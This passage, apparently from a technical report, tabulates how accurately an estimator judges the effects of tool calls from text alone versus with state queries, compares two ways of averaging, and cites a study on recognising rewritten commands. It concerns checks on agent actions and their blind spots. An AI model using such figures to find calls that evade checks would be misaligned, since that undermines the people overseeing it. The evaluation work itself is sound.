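| Class | Calls | Correct from text alone | Correct with state queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments name everything | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Depends on current state | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Depends on hidden server logic | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| Runs arbitrary code | 5 | 0 | 0 |
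| Average over all calls | 100 | 63% | 81% |
| Average over the four classes | | 31% | 55% |

The estimator that reads only text gets 63% of the calls right, mostly because simple calls are common. Its score falls to 31% when each class has equal weight. Taneja and Weber also had to choose how to weight their results. Their program recognised 75% of rewritten commands when each command counted equally, but 52% when each rewriting technique did. They used the lower figure as their main result because the techniques the program handled well had the most examples.

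Neither average accounts for how much damage a call could do. If the five calls that run arbitrary code could each delete a home directory, they would matter more than the 60 simple ones. A test should therefore also report the largest underestimate in each class and the call that caused it.
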